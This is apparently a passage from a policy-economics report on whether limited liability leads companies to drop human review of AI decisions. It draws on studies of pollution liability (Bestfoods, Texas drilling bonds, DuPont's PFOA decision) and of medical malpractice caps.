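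The companies will spend the $1 million on retraining only if it saves them more than that. If victims could collect 10% of the loss from the two companies together, retraining would save the companies $5 million a year, and they would do it. If victims could collect only 1%, it would save $500,000, and they would not. A contract can move this liability from one company to the other, but it cannot make either of them responsible for the other 99%. The ten million potential victims would gain $50 million a year from retraining, or $5 each, and could easily afford it. But they do not know they are potential victims, and organising them would cost more than $5 each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that contracts allocate losses between deployer and provider "but not to the person harmed".

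Bargaining between the companies themselves can also fall short. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that each want a chatbot. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety training, the agencies bargain over the fee, and each agency can then pay for extra training of its own. The developer may spend too little because its training benefits every agency, but it receives only part of that benefit through fees. The outcome is similar in the model if the developer is liable for accidents, because it recovers the cost through higher fees. The model covers small errors that already harm the agencies through lost reputation or fines, not catastrophes or harm to strangers.

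### Routine errors

Reviewers also catch small mistakes that the deployer would have paid for itself, such as a refund sent twice or an order shipped to the wrong address. Let R be the yearly saving from catching these. The company then keeps review if:

R + d × min(sL, A) ≥ C

This paragraph is an inference from the rule, not a result from the literature. As AI models improve, they make fewer routine mistakes and R shrinks. Once R is small, the case for review rests on the second term, which counts only the part of a catastrophe's losses that the company would pay. A company could therefore keep its reviewers for years and then dismiss them even though the possible catastrophe, the law and its own finances had not changed.

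Suppose the company with $20 billion expects to pay 2% of the $10 billion loss. The catastrophe alone makes review worth $1 million a year to it, half of what review costs. But its reviewers also catch 3,000 routine mistakes a year that would each cost it $1,000, so R is $3 million and review is worth $4 million. A better model then leaves only 800 of these mistakes a year for reviewers to catch. Review is now worth $1.8 million a year, less than the $2 million it costs, so the company dismisses its reviewers. Its yearly profit rises by $200,000, while other people's expected losses rise by $49 million.

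Better models may also make catastrophes rarer. If d fell in step with routine mistakes, by almost three quarters, review would still prevent about $13 million a year in expected catastrophic losses. Society could do without the reviewers only if d fell by at least 96%. A fall that large is possible, but fewer routine mistakes are weak evidence of it, because a rare disaster may have causes that never produce a wrong refund. Reviewers may also become less useful because their attention fades. Htin describes this as vigilance decrement, the loss of attention in people who monitor a system that is nearly always right. A reviewer who used to find ten mistakes a day and now finds one a month is more likely to miss the mistake that matters.

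Many companies review AI decisions now, but if the inference is right, this may show only that their systems still make enough everyday mistakes that catching them covers the cost of the reviewers.

### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a related conclusion from a formal model. They argue that AI makes doing work cheap but leaves checking it expensive, because checking takes experienced people's time. In section 6.3, a company chooses how many AI agents to run and how much to spend on verification, which includes human review. The risk from unchecked work is proportional to the amount of work the agents do, the share of it that people do not verify, and how far the agents' behaviour departs from what people want. For each unit of this risk, the company pays a price ℓ, called the "priced liability wedge". Lawsuits, insurance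 requirements, disclosure rules and damage to the company's reputation can all raise ℓ.

For a given number of agents, the company chooses its verification spending to minimise the sum of that spending and ℓ times the unverified risk. It stops when another dollar would save less than a dollar of liability. Spending therefore rises with ℓ and with the number of agents, and falls as the agents become better aligned with what people want. As ℓ approaches zero, spending falls towards the minimum feasible level, and the company runs agents whose work nobody checks.

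Most of this translates into the symbols used above:

| Catalini and colleagues | Equivalent in the combined rule |
|---|---|
| Verification spending, C(B) | C, the yearly cost of review |
| Unverified risk that the spending removes | d × L |
| Priced liability wedge, ℓ | s, the share of the loss the company pays |
| No equivalent | A, the company's assets |

In these terms, the company keeps human review as long as s × d × L is at least C, which is the combined rule for a company that can always pay. The main difference is that the model's company chooses how much to spend, while the company in the $10 billion example either has reviewers or does not. The model leaves out bankruptcy, so it probably understates the problem for the largest accidents.

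The model also assumes that verification works. Spending more always lets people check more of the agents' work, and checked work is safe, so the model leaves out reviewers who approve everything. It includes only one kind of harm, which shrinks evenly as agents improve, so it cannot show routine mistakes disappearing while the risk of a rare catastrophe remains. The result that verification spending falls to the minimum at zero liability also depends on a simplification. In the full version of the company's profit, output depends on how much of the work people verify, which gives the company a reason to check even if nobody can sue it. Catalini and colleagues leave this benefit out when they work out verification spending. It resembles R, and while it is large, spending need not fall to the minimum.

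Catalini and colleagues do not test any of this with data or estimate ℓ for any company or industry. If its assumptions hold, the model shows that weak liability would lead a profit-seeking company to check too little, but it cannot show how weak liability is now.

In a separate calculation, they give another reason why companies may check too little. A company pays the full cost of its verification, but other companies can use the tools, precedents and knowledge about failures that it produces. They assume that each company takes account of only a fraction of the social cost of its unverified work. That fraction, which is also close to s, falls towards zero when enforcement is lax or harms are "diffuse and delayed".

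### Reputation, customers and regulators

Besides paying damages, a company can lose customers over an error. Suppose the company with $20 billion expects to pay 1% of the $10 billion loss, or $100 million, in damages. Review is worth its cost only if the company stands to lose another $300 million, which would happen if a scandal drove away enough customers to lower its value by 1.5%. A loss of that size seems plausible for a company that sells to the public.

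Armour and colleagues examined how companies' share prices reacted to 341 enforcement cases that the United Kingdom's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange brought between 2001 and 2011. These cases were unusually well suited to the purpose because the authorities announced nothing until a case was over, then published the offence and the penalty together. On average, companies lost nearly nine times as much in market value from damaged reputation as they paid in fines, but only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. When it had harmed people who did not trade with the company, such as the victims of money laundering, share prices did not react. Armour and colleagues had expected a difference, because customers have a reason to leave a company that cheats its customers but can still trust one that harmed strangers with their own business.

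Studies of pollution, where the victims are also mostly strangers, point the same way. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value after news of a violation, but only about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study with newer data and again found that the reputational penalty was insignificant on average.

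These studies cover banks and polluters, not AI, and the public might be less forgiving of a company whose software ruined ten million people. Reputation may still be a good substitute for liability when an AI system harms the deployer's own customers, as when a bank's software empties their accounts, but it is a poor one when the software harms other people. Armour, Mayer and Polo drew the policy conclusion in a VoxEU column, arguing that penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties than for wrongs against customers or investors.

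Customers can also demand safety before anything goes wrong. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the companies that use an AI model to spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of their industry as a whole. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins business from its rivals. This supports the stakes-based argument, but only for accidents that cost the agency something. The effect may also be weak where customers cannot observe how careful a company is. Catalini and colleagues expect a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, so the cheaper unchecked work drives out the checked work.

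A regulator can fine a company for having no reviewers without waiting for an accident, a lawsuit or a loss of customers. If there is a 10% chance each year of an inspection that leads to a $30 million fine, a company that drops review expects to lose $3 million a year, so it keeps review even if s is zero. The EU's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Htin objects that such laws require someone to be present without ensuring that this person can catch errors. A company with no other reason to want good review will look for the cheapest reviewers an inspector would accept, just as it would if courts accepted a signature as due care.

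### Reviewers who absorb the blame

A company may also keep reviewers who prevent no errors because having them reduces what it pays. Elish, a researcher who has studied accidents in automated systems, called a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) defines the term as the human nearest to a system taking the blame for failures of the wider system, especially where human review amounts to rubber-stamping. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who now has to check a chatbot's output and is blamed for missing its recommendation of a dangerous combination of medicines.

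Some experimental evidence supports this. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a team of two shared responsibility for a bad outcome, people held a human more responsible if the teammate was an AI system than if it was another person, although the tasks were identical. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls her a "liability sponge". She was partly at fault because she had been streaming a television show at the time, but he argues that people who passively monitor a mostly reliable system predictably lose concentration.

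Let p be the yearly chance of an accident without review, and suppose that having a reviewer lowers the company's share of the loss from s to t. For a company that can pay in full, review is worth:

d × t × L + p × (s − t) × L

The first part is the value of preventing accidents, and the second is the value of shifting blame. Suppose the company with $20 billion has reviewers who catch no errors but reduce its share of the loss from 10% to 7%. The first part is then zero and the second is 1% × 3% × $10 billion, or $3 million a year, so the company gains by spending $2 million on reviewers. Society loses the $2 million, and victims recover $3 million a year less on average, because an individual reviewer cannot pay such sums. The value of shifting blame rises with L, so higher stakes make this worse.

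How often this happens depends on who employs the reviewer. In American law, an employer is generally liable for its employees' fault as well as its own. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two together. A company whose own staff review its AI system so cannot expect to reduce its damages by blaming them, though they may still draw criticism or criminal charges away from its managers. Blaming the reviewer helps a company more when the reviewer works for someone else. For example, a developer can sell a medical chatbot on the condition that the hospital checks every answer, and a deployer can hire contractors to approve decisions. The hospital or the contractors may then have to pay for a mistake that they had neither the time nor the information to prevent.

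## What polluters and oil drillers did when their liability changed

In theory, a company takes less care when it expects to pay for less of the harm it causes. To test this, researchers need a change in what companies expect to pay that is unrelated to how careful they already were. Court rulings and insurance rules have produced several such changes in American environmental law. Pollution also suits the test because most of its victims are people outside the company and government agencies keep records of what companies release.

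### Parent companies after the Bestfoods ruling

A company that owns a factory through a subsidiary can normally lose only what it put into the subsidiary. In some parts of the United States, toxic waste law used to put more of the parent company's money at risk. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make the owners or operators of a contaminated site pay for its cleanup, even after the site has closed. The average cleanup costs $43 million, which is more than many subsidiaries have.

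Congress did not say when a parent company counts as an operator, and the federal appeals courts disagreed. In some regions, a parent had to pay if it controlled its subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In others, it had to pay only if a court pierced the corporate veil. In 1998 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is liable as an operator only if it runs the polluting facility itself, and that normal supervision of a subsidiary is not enough.

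The ruling gave parents more protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They used the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. They compared plants owned by the same company, for example one in California, where the law changed, and one in Ohio, where it did not. They also accounted for nationwide trends in each chemical.

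In the five years after the ruling, releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% in the affected plants relative to the others. Akey and Appel found no clear change in releases into air or water, which Superfund enforcement focuses on less. Plants with no parent company, which the ruling should not have affected, did not increase their releases. A local recession or a change in local attitudes would probably have affected these plants too, so this is good evidence that the ruling caused the increase.

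The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because more than four fifths of the observations show no ground releases and percentage changes are sensitive to how researchers treat zeros. Plants report their own figures, although an EPA audit found that these were within 3% of surveyors' estimates in most industries. The EPA may also have enforced the rules less strictly, because it had less to gain from pursuing a nearly bankrupt subsidiary once it could no longer hold the parent liable. This could explain part of the increase.

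### Whether the plants spent less on prevention

Akey and Appel found no clear change in the affected plants' output or number of employees, so higher production does not appear to explain the increase in pollution. Plants report their measures to reduce pollution, known as abatement, to another EPA database. Measures that changed the production process, such as new equipment or better control of chemical reactions, became 15% to 17% less common. Akey and Appel conclude that lower investment in abatement drove the increase in pollution. That is reasonable, but the database records only whether a plant took a measure, not how much it spent.

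Limited liability did not reduce every kind of care. Changes to operating practices, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, did not become less common.

The increase in pollution came from subsidiaries with poorer credit scores, and releases from the others did not rise. This fits the theory, since a parent's protection matters only if its subsidiary cannot pay. The increase was about three times as large for parents closer to financial distress as for healthier ones. It was also larger for companies whose executives' pay rose more with swings in the share price, which fits the concern that managers' contracts can encourage risk. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the affected and unaffected plants within the subgroups differed in other ways.

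The ruling also seems to have left the subsidiaries with less to lose. The share of them with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left less money in their subsidiaries, or the subsidiaries may have faced more cleanup costs. If parents left less money, then a company's assets, A, are partly the owners' choice, and stronger protection encourages them to choose a lower figure. Akey and Appel found no reliable increase in closures, but closures were so rare that their test could easily have missed an increase.

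Shareholders appear to have gained. In the week or two around the Supreme Court hearing, shares of parent companies with many plants in the affected regions returned 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points more than those of other parent companies. The evidence here is weaker, because returns did not differ around the ruling itself. Akey and Appel suggest that investors had already guessed the outcome from the hearing.

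The increase of 5% to 9% is modest, but the ruling removed only one of several reasons for care. Other federal rules still governed waste at working plants, and solvent subsidiaries still had to pay for their own cleanups. The increase would probably have been much larger if every source of liability had disappeared.

### Texas drillers who had to post a bond

Texas changed the law in the opposite direction. An oil company that goes out of business may leave behind unplugged wells, which can pollute groundwater. A well with no solvent owner becomes an orphan well, and the public usually has to pay to plug it. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, a 2001 law required drillers to buy private insurance against damage beyond their own assets. Insurers set premiums according to a driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage.

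The usual form of cover is a bond, under which a financial company promises to pay the state if the driller does not. The Texas Statutes (1991) set the amount at $25,000 for a company with up to ten wells, $50,000 for one with 11 to 99, and $250,000 for one with 100 or more. Another section of the statutes lets companies choose a bond of $2 per foot of well depth instead.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the staggered introduction of the rule in Texas to measure its effects. Drillers renew their licences once a year, in a month that the state regulator assigns. The rule applied to each driller from its first renewal after February 2002, so some companies had to comply almost a year before others for reasons they could not influence. In the online appendix, Boomhower checked that companies with different renewal months were similar in output and number of leases.

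Many small companies left the industry, while the largest hardly reacted. The table shows the percentage of active companies in each size group that left each year, counted from March to the following February.

| Size of company | 2001 | 2002 (bonds begin) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
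| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest companies had yearly revenue of less than about $27,000 in 2010 dollars, so even the lowest bond was roughly equal to a year's revenue. A company pays only a premium, not the whole bond, but an insurer has good reason to be wary of such a small customer. The cost was minor for companies in the largest fifth, which had revenue of more than $1 million.

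The small companies that stayed reduced their output by about 5% when the rule reached them. Boomhower repeated the calculation for the three years before and the three years after, when nothing changed at renewal, and found no measurable effect. Many leases changed hands in the two months before a company's renewal. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, although some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower thinks the social cost of that production may have exceeded its benefit.

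The environmental damage fell sharply. Companies that left the industry before the rule took full effect had abandoned about 0.08 orphan wells per lease they operated, compared with about 0.025 for those that left afterwards. The total fell from about 16 orphan wells a month to about three, and the rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. Among the largest fifth of companies, the change in orphan wells was too small to distinguish from zero.

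These environmental results compare the years before and after the change, so they are less certain than the results on exit and output. Other changes over the same years, such as higher oil prices, could also make a company less likely to abandon a well. The fall in orphan wells also combines two effects, because the riskiest drillers left and the rest may have become more careful. Which effect was larger may not matter to a government that wants fewer orphan wells, but it does matter for predicting what any one company will do.

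Bonds also cost careful companies money. Oil & Gas Journal's *When wells go idle* reports that bonding requirements weigh heavily on operators' cash flow. Some of the small drillers that left Texas may have been safe operators that couldn't afford the premium, which is the problem Shavell identified with minimum asset requirements. But production shifted towards companies with better records, which suggests that such cases were not typical.

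A bond also covers only its stated amount. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer at Haynes Boone, says in the firm's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026) that there often isn't much money left by the time a bankruptcy reaches environmental costs. More than 20 years after the bond rule, some Texas drillers can still leave behind more damage than the money set aside will cover.

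### DuPont's decision in 1984

The Bestfoods and Texas studies found the strongest effects among companies with little to lose. DuPont, by contrast, was one of the largest and most respected companies in the United States, and could have paid for the harm it did. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents revealed in lawsuits to reconstruct why DuPont released a toxic chemical for six decades.

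DuPont used the chemical, PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 its scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. Employees then quietly collected local tap water and found PFOA in it. In May 1984, executives met to consider whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but build an incinerator to reduce the releases, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives chose to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled its production of PFOA.

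Shapira and Zingales estimated what each option was worth in 1984 dollars:

| Item | Value in 1984 dollars |
|---|---|
| Profit from making Teflon with PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of nearby residents | At least $369 million |
| Legal payments that DuPont eventually made | About $100 million |

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The estimated harm is about 20 times the cost of the incinerator, even though the estimate covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaves out all environmental damage. The best option for society was clearly to keep making Teflon and burn the waste.

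DuPont's own calculation was different because it paid so late. In 2005 it agreed to pay about $107 million to settle a class action, to finance health studies and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and to pay the EPA $16.5 million. In 2017 it settled about 3,500 individual lawsuits for $670 million. These payments total more than $1.1 billion. Shapira and Zingales discounted them to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt that year, and got $100 million. At that rate, the $670 million paid in 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984.

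The incinerator was therefore worth its cost to shareholders only if it was likely enough to save DuPont the $100 million. If q is the probability of being caught and made to pay, and the incinerator would have prevented the whole liability, the condition is:

q × $100 million ≥ $18.8 million

DuPont would break even if its chance of being caught was about 19%. Its managers expected trouble, and an internal document called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". But a large possible payment is a weak deterrent if it is unlikely and decades away. DuPont's assets did not limit what it would pay, but its share of the loss was small. Even if it was certain to be caught, it would have paid about 27% of the harm in 1984 dollars. With a 10% chance of being caught, its expected share was 2.7%.

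No document records what probability the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19%, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events:

- The farmers who first sued found, through a family connection, a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew how to read their files.
- Managers had discussed PFOA candidly in emails, without realising that the company's servers kept them and that a court could order their release.
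- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people who were exposed to a toxic substance, but not yet ill, claim the cost of medical monitoring.
- The lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to six diseases.

If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four was about 6%. This leaves out other ways DuPont could have been caught, such as by a whistleblower or a determined regulator. The 2005 payments, about two thirds of the $100 million, also depended on only three of the events, because DuPont agreed to them before the health study took place. At 50% each, the chance of those three events was 12.5%. Using that figure for the 2005 payments gives an expected penalty of about $10 million, still well below the cost of the incinerator.

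The 19% figure also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. If its managers had expected that damage to cost another $100 million in 1984 dollars, the break-even probability would have been about 9%. Shapira and Zingales think reputation gave the executives little reason to be careful. By the time the news broke, those involved in the 1980s had died, had retired or were not mentioned in the press.

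High interest rates also made delay unusually valuable in 1984. With interest at 5% and inflation at 2%, the same payments would have been worth about $304 million and the incinerator would have cost about $34 million, for a break-even probability of about 11%. Delay would still have favoured polluting, but less strongly.

DuPont also influenced its chance of being caught. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of PFOA, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The company ran workshops to teach employees what not to write down. Shapira and Zingales point out that higher penalties may therefore make a company try harder to hide what it knows. Their preferred remedies would mostly bring information out sooner.

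The documents do not prove that the executives weighed costs and benefits in this way. According to the record of the 1984 meeting, there was a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels. In a 2017 working paper, Shapira and Zingales described the polluting as a rational decision that was optimal for the company under reasonable probabilities of detection. The 2026 version concludes more cautiously that polluting "may very well have been" the best choice for shareholders. DuPont is also a single case, so it cannot show how common such decisions are. Shapira and Zingales chose it because conventional theories of deterrence count well-established companies with reputations to protect among the least likely to commit serious misconduct. There is some sign that other chemical companies kept quiet too. When the EPA offered the industry a limited amnesty in 1991, companies sent in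 11,000 reports of possible risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

### When lenders share the loss

A 2008 court ruling against Apex Oil made it harder for companies to escape some cleanup costs through bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that bond prices fell and loans became more expensive for companies that released the chemicals covered by the ruling and were close to bankruptcy. These companies also polluted less. The results fit the Bestfoods study, where liability moved in the opposite direction, and suggest that lenders can press a financially weak company to be careful once their own money is at risk.

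Akey and Appel note, however, that several studies of companies in financial danger did not find that they took more risk at other people's expense. In one of these, *Growing Out of Trouble?*, Gormley and Matsa (2010) found that many companies facing the risk of very large legal losses bought other businesses, which gave them more income to survive on. A manager whose career depends on the company may prefer this to a gamble. Buying a business protects the buyer but does nothing for the people the company might harm, so the finding doesn't show that these companies took better precautions.

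### Applying this to human review

DuPont's incinerator is the closest of these precautions to human review. Almost all of its cost was the $1 million a year to run it, just as the main cost of review is reviewers' wages, and nearly all of the benefit would have gone to people outside the company. The Bestfoods plants kept up their output while doing less to prevent pollution. A deployer could similarly process as many decisions with fewer people checking them, and its customers might not notice.

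The plants' operating practices are a reason for doubt. Maintenance and record-keeping are routine work by staff, so they resemble human review more than new equipment does, and the Bestfoods ruling did not make plants less likely to improve them. This may be because good practices pay for themselves by reducing waste. If so, a company would also keep human review as long as its reviewers caught enough routine errors to cover their cost.

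How soon a harm appears also matters, because even at DuPont's discount rate a dollar due in five years counts as about 63 cents today. If a bank's software sends money to the wrong account, the customer will notice within days, and a record of the decision may help her prove what happened. An unfair loan refusal could go unnoticed for years, because an applicant rarely knows how the software treated anyone else. DuPont's case is a better guide to errors that take years to notice.

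Human review is also easier to restore than clean groundwater. A deployer that dismissed its reviewers can hire new ones within months, whereas the PFOA that DuPont released stayed in the environment. This limits the harm if small errors come first and persuade the company to rehire. But it also makes trying to do without review cheaper, for instance in a bad year. Companies may therefore adjust review faster than factory equipment when their liability changes.

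The largest difference between these industries and AI deployment is how much outsiders can see. Plants have to report their releases in pounds, and an inspector can count unplugged wells, but a deployer's staff list does not show whether its reviewers read what they approve. Researchers would struggle to repeat the Bestfoods study for human review without a public record of how often reviewers stop a decision. Insurers in Texas could look at a driller's safety record, but ten years without a catastrophe is little evidence about a deployer whose worst accident is expected once in a thousand years. If deployers had to post bonds, insurers might still keep out companies with too little money, as they seem to have done with the smallest drillers.

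## What malpractice limits did to the amount of checking in medicine

Much of medicine consists of checking. A doctor orders a scan in case the first diagnosis was wrong, and a surgical team counts its instruments before closing a wound. Several changes in American law have altered what doctors risk when they skip such checks, and researchers have measured the effects on both the checks and the patients. Medicine is therefore a closer comparison to human review of AI decisions than incinerators or oil wells.

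Most of this research concerns defensive medicine, which is care that doctors provide mainly to avoid lawsuits. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 findings and describes two forms. A doctor may order unnecessary tests so that nobody can accuse her of missing something, or she may avoid a risky procedure that the patient needs.

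### How a cap affects a doctor who has insurance

In a malpractice case, a court can award economic damages for medical bills and lost wages, and noneconomic damages for pain and suffering. According to *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2015), nearly thirty states cap noneconomic damages, which generally make up over half of a malpractice award.

Doctors pay hardly any malpractice damages themselves. Currie and MacLeod (2006) note in *First Do No Harm?* that claims seldom exceed a doctor's insurance cover. Insurers set premiums by specialty and area, not by the doctor's own record, and doctors can pass premiums on in their fees. A doctor's share of the damages, s, is therefore close to zero even without a cap.

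But doctors have good reason to fear a lawsuit more than the award, because a suit also takes their time, causes stress and damages their reputation, none of which insurance covers. Federal law requires any payment made for a doctor to be recorded in a national data bank, which hospitals can search before they hire her. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a finding that 31% of American doctors have faced a malpractice suit, although over 70% of the suits led to no payment.

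A cap on damages can protect doctors by making suits less worthwhile for lawyers. Suppose a patient has lost $100,000 in wages and bills and could win another $900,000 for pain and suffering. Her lawyer would take a third of the award, has a 50% chance of winning and would spend $80,000 on the case. His expected fee is about $167,000, so he takes the case. If the state caps noneconomic damages at $250,000, his expected fee falls to about $58,000, less than he would spend, and he turns the patient away. The cap spares the doctor a suit, even though the doctor's insurer would have paid the damages.

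Frakes and Jena cite an estimate that damages caps reduced the number of malpractice claims by about 29%, but say that results have varied widely between studies. Sharkey (2005) argued in *Unintended Consequences of Medical Malpractice Damages Caps* that lawyers respond to a cap by pursuing other kinds of damages more vigorously, which would weaken its effect. Among the studies with stronger designs that Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed, ten findings on noneconomic caps or on tort reform in general showed a lower malpractice risk for doctors, three showed no effect and none showed a higher risk.

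### Military patients who cannot sue

The US military runs a health system for its personnel and their families. Federal law bars active-duty patients from suing the doctors or the government over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their dependents can sue over treatment in the same hospital, and anyone in the system can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate the effect of removing the threat of a lawsuit entirely.

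Frakes and Gruber measured how much less care active-duty patients received on base than off base. They compared this gap with the gap for patients who could sue in either place, because military hospitals may treat everyone differently from civilian ones. They also used the closure of military hospitals, which moved some active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. According to their online appendix, a closure made patients who lived nearby 23% less likely to receive their inpatient care in a military hospital.

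Both methods gave similar results. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, which included X-rays, heart traces, CT scans and endoscopies. The difference in care remained when Frakes and Gruber looked only at conditions that patients could not easily put off treating, so it probably does not come from doctors admitting different patients.

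Frakes and Gruber compared deaths, unplanned readmissions and patient safety incidents, and found no measurable harm to patients who could not sue. In an interview published as *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs* (2018), Gruber concluded that doctors treat patients less intensively when they cannot be sued, but that the effect on American health spending is limited.

The researchers did not consider their results on harm conclusive. Only 0.47% of the patients in the appendix died within 90 days, partly because people on active duty tend to be healthy, and a small increase in a rate that low is hard to detect. Suppose the tests that doctors skipped would have cost $200 each and saved one life per 20,000 patients. If society values a life at $10 million, each test was worth $500, so skipping it was a mistake. Yet skipping it for every patient would have raised the death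 rate only from 0.47% to 0.475%. The sampling error in a simple average of all 2.45 million records is about 0.004 percentage points, and comparisons between groups are less exact. The study is good evidence against a large harm, but it could not have detected a small one that was still worth preventing.

*Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023), a later study, suggests more caution about the military system. It found that mothers who gave birth off base received slightly more intensive care and had notably better outcomes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of liability, because many of these mothers could sue in either place, but it shows that outcomes can differ between on-base and off-base hospitals even when care differs only slightly.

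### Hospital accidents after states adopted caps

Some checks prevent accidents that hospitals can count. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied these accidents using the Patient Safety Indicators, government measures of adverse events in hospitals such as objects that surgeons leave inside patients and bloodstream infections from the tubes that carry drugs into large veins. The study compared five states that adopted caps in the early 2000s (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Texas and South Carolina) with other states over the same period.

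Preventable accidents became more common in the states with caps. Relias Media, a publisher of news for health professionals, quotes the working paper as attributing the increase to a "gradual relaxation of care" or a failure to reinforce standards. The increase covered accidents that often lead to lawsuits, such as a foreign body left in a patient, and others that rarely do, such as infections. That pattern suggests that hospitals became less careful in general, and is less consistent with each doctor judging which mistakes might lead to a lawsuit.

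The size of the increase is less certain. *Medical Malpractice "Caps" Can Harm Patient Safety and Increase Health Care Costs*, a fact sheet by the Center for Justice & Democracy, cites an estimate of 16% more adverse events, but the group argues against caps. The claim in the published version of the study is also narrower than in the working paper. According to a summary from the consulting firm where Zabinski works, Zabinski and Black found an increase in "certain non-fatal" events. Because only five states adopted caps, other changes in those states at the same time could affect the result, including changes in how carefully their hospitals recorded accidents.

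### Births and shared liability

Childbirth is a useful test because doctors have a financial reason to intervene. Currie and MacLeod, who studied American births from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their malpractice laws, report that fees for a Caesarean section were roughly double those for a normal delivery. A Caesarean is also quicker for the doctor, but an unnecessary one puts the mother at risk.

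In their model, a doctor chooses how careful to be by weighing the effort of avoiding errors against H, the cost she expects to bear if she makes one. A cap that lowers H leads her to make more errors, and it can also change whether she operates. Suppose a Caesarean earns her $1,000 more than waiting but is two percentage points more likely to involve an error. If H is $60,000, the added risk costs her $1,200 on average, so she waits. If a cap reduces H to $40,000, the added risk costs her only $800, so she operates. Less liability can therefore lead to more surgery, contrary to the usual idea of defensive medicine.

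Currie and MacLeod expected limits on joint and several liability to work the other way. If a doctor and a nurse were both at fault, a patient could collect everything from the hospital that employed the nurse, and the doctor might also have to answer for the hospital's errors. States that reformed the rule generally allowed patients to collect the full amount only from a defendant who was at least half to blame. Currie and MacLeod write the doctor's expected liability as a weighted sum:

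λ × (cost of the doctor's own errors) + (1 − λ) × (cost of the hospital's errors)

Currie and MacLeod treat the reform as an increase in λ, which makes a doctor's liability depend more on her own care. If defendants could cheaply recover money from each other after a trial, λ would make no difference, because each would pay for their own errors anyway. They argue that lawsuits are too complicated for this to happen reliably.

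The results fit the model:

| Outcome | After a cap on noneconomic damages | After limits on joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | Up about 5% | Down about 7% |
| Preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding | Up about 6% | Down about 13% |
| Complications doctors can't prevent, such as breech births | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Low scores for the baby's condition at birth | No clear effect | No clear effect |

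The timing of changes in Caesareans supports the view that doctors were reacting to liability. A new cap applies only to later injuries, so doctors have no reason to change anything before it takes effect. When a court strikes down a cap, however, doctors can lose its protection even for earlier births. The estimates suggest that doctors performed fewer Caesareans in the 12 months before courts struck down caps, while the number did not change in the 12 months before new caps began. The size of the cap also seemed to matter, since a cap of $1.6 million or more would have had almost no effect on Caesareans.

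The findings on joint liability are more reliable than those on caps. The effect of caps on complications became less certain when Currie and MacLeod left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. Frakes and Jena cite a later study by Iizuka, which found a link between complications in childbirth and some other reforms, but not noneconomic caps. Safrin (2018), in *The C-Section Epidemic*, compared Caesarean rates nationally and found that women in states with caps were no less likely to have the operation than women in states without them. This comparison is simple, but it also counts against the idea that fear of lawsuits is the main cause of Caesareans.

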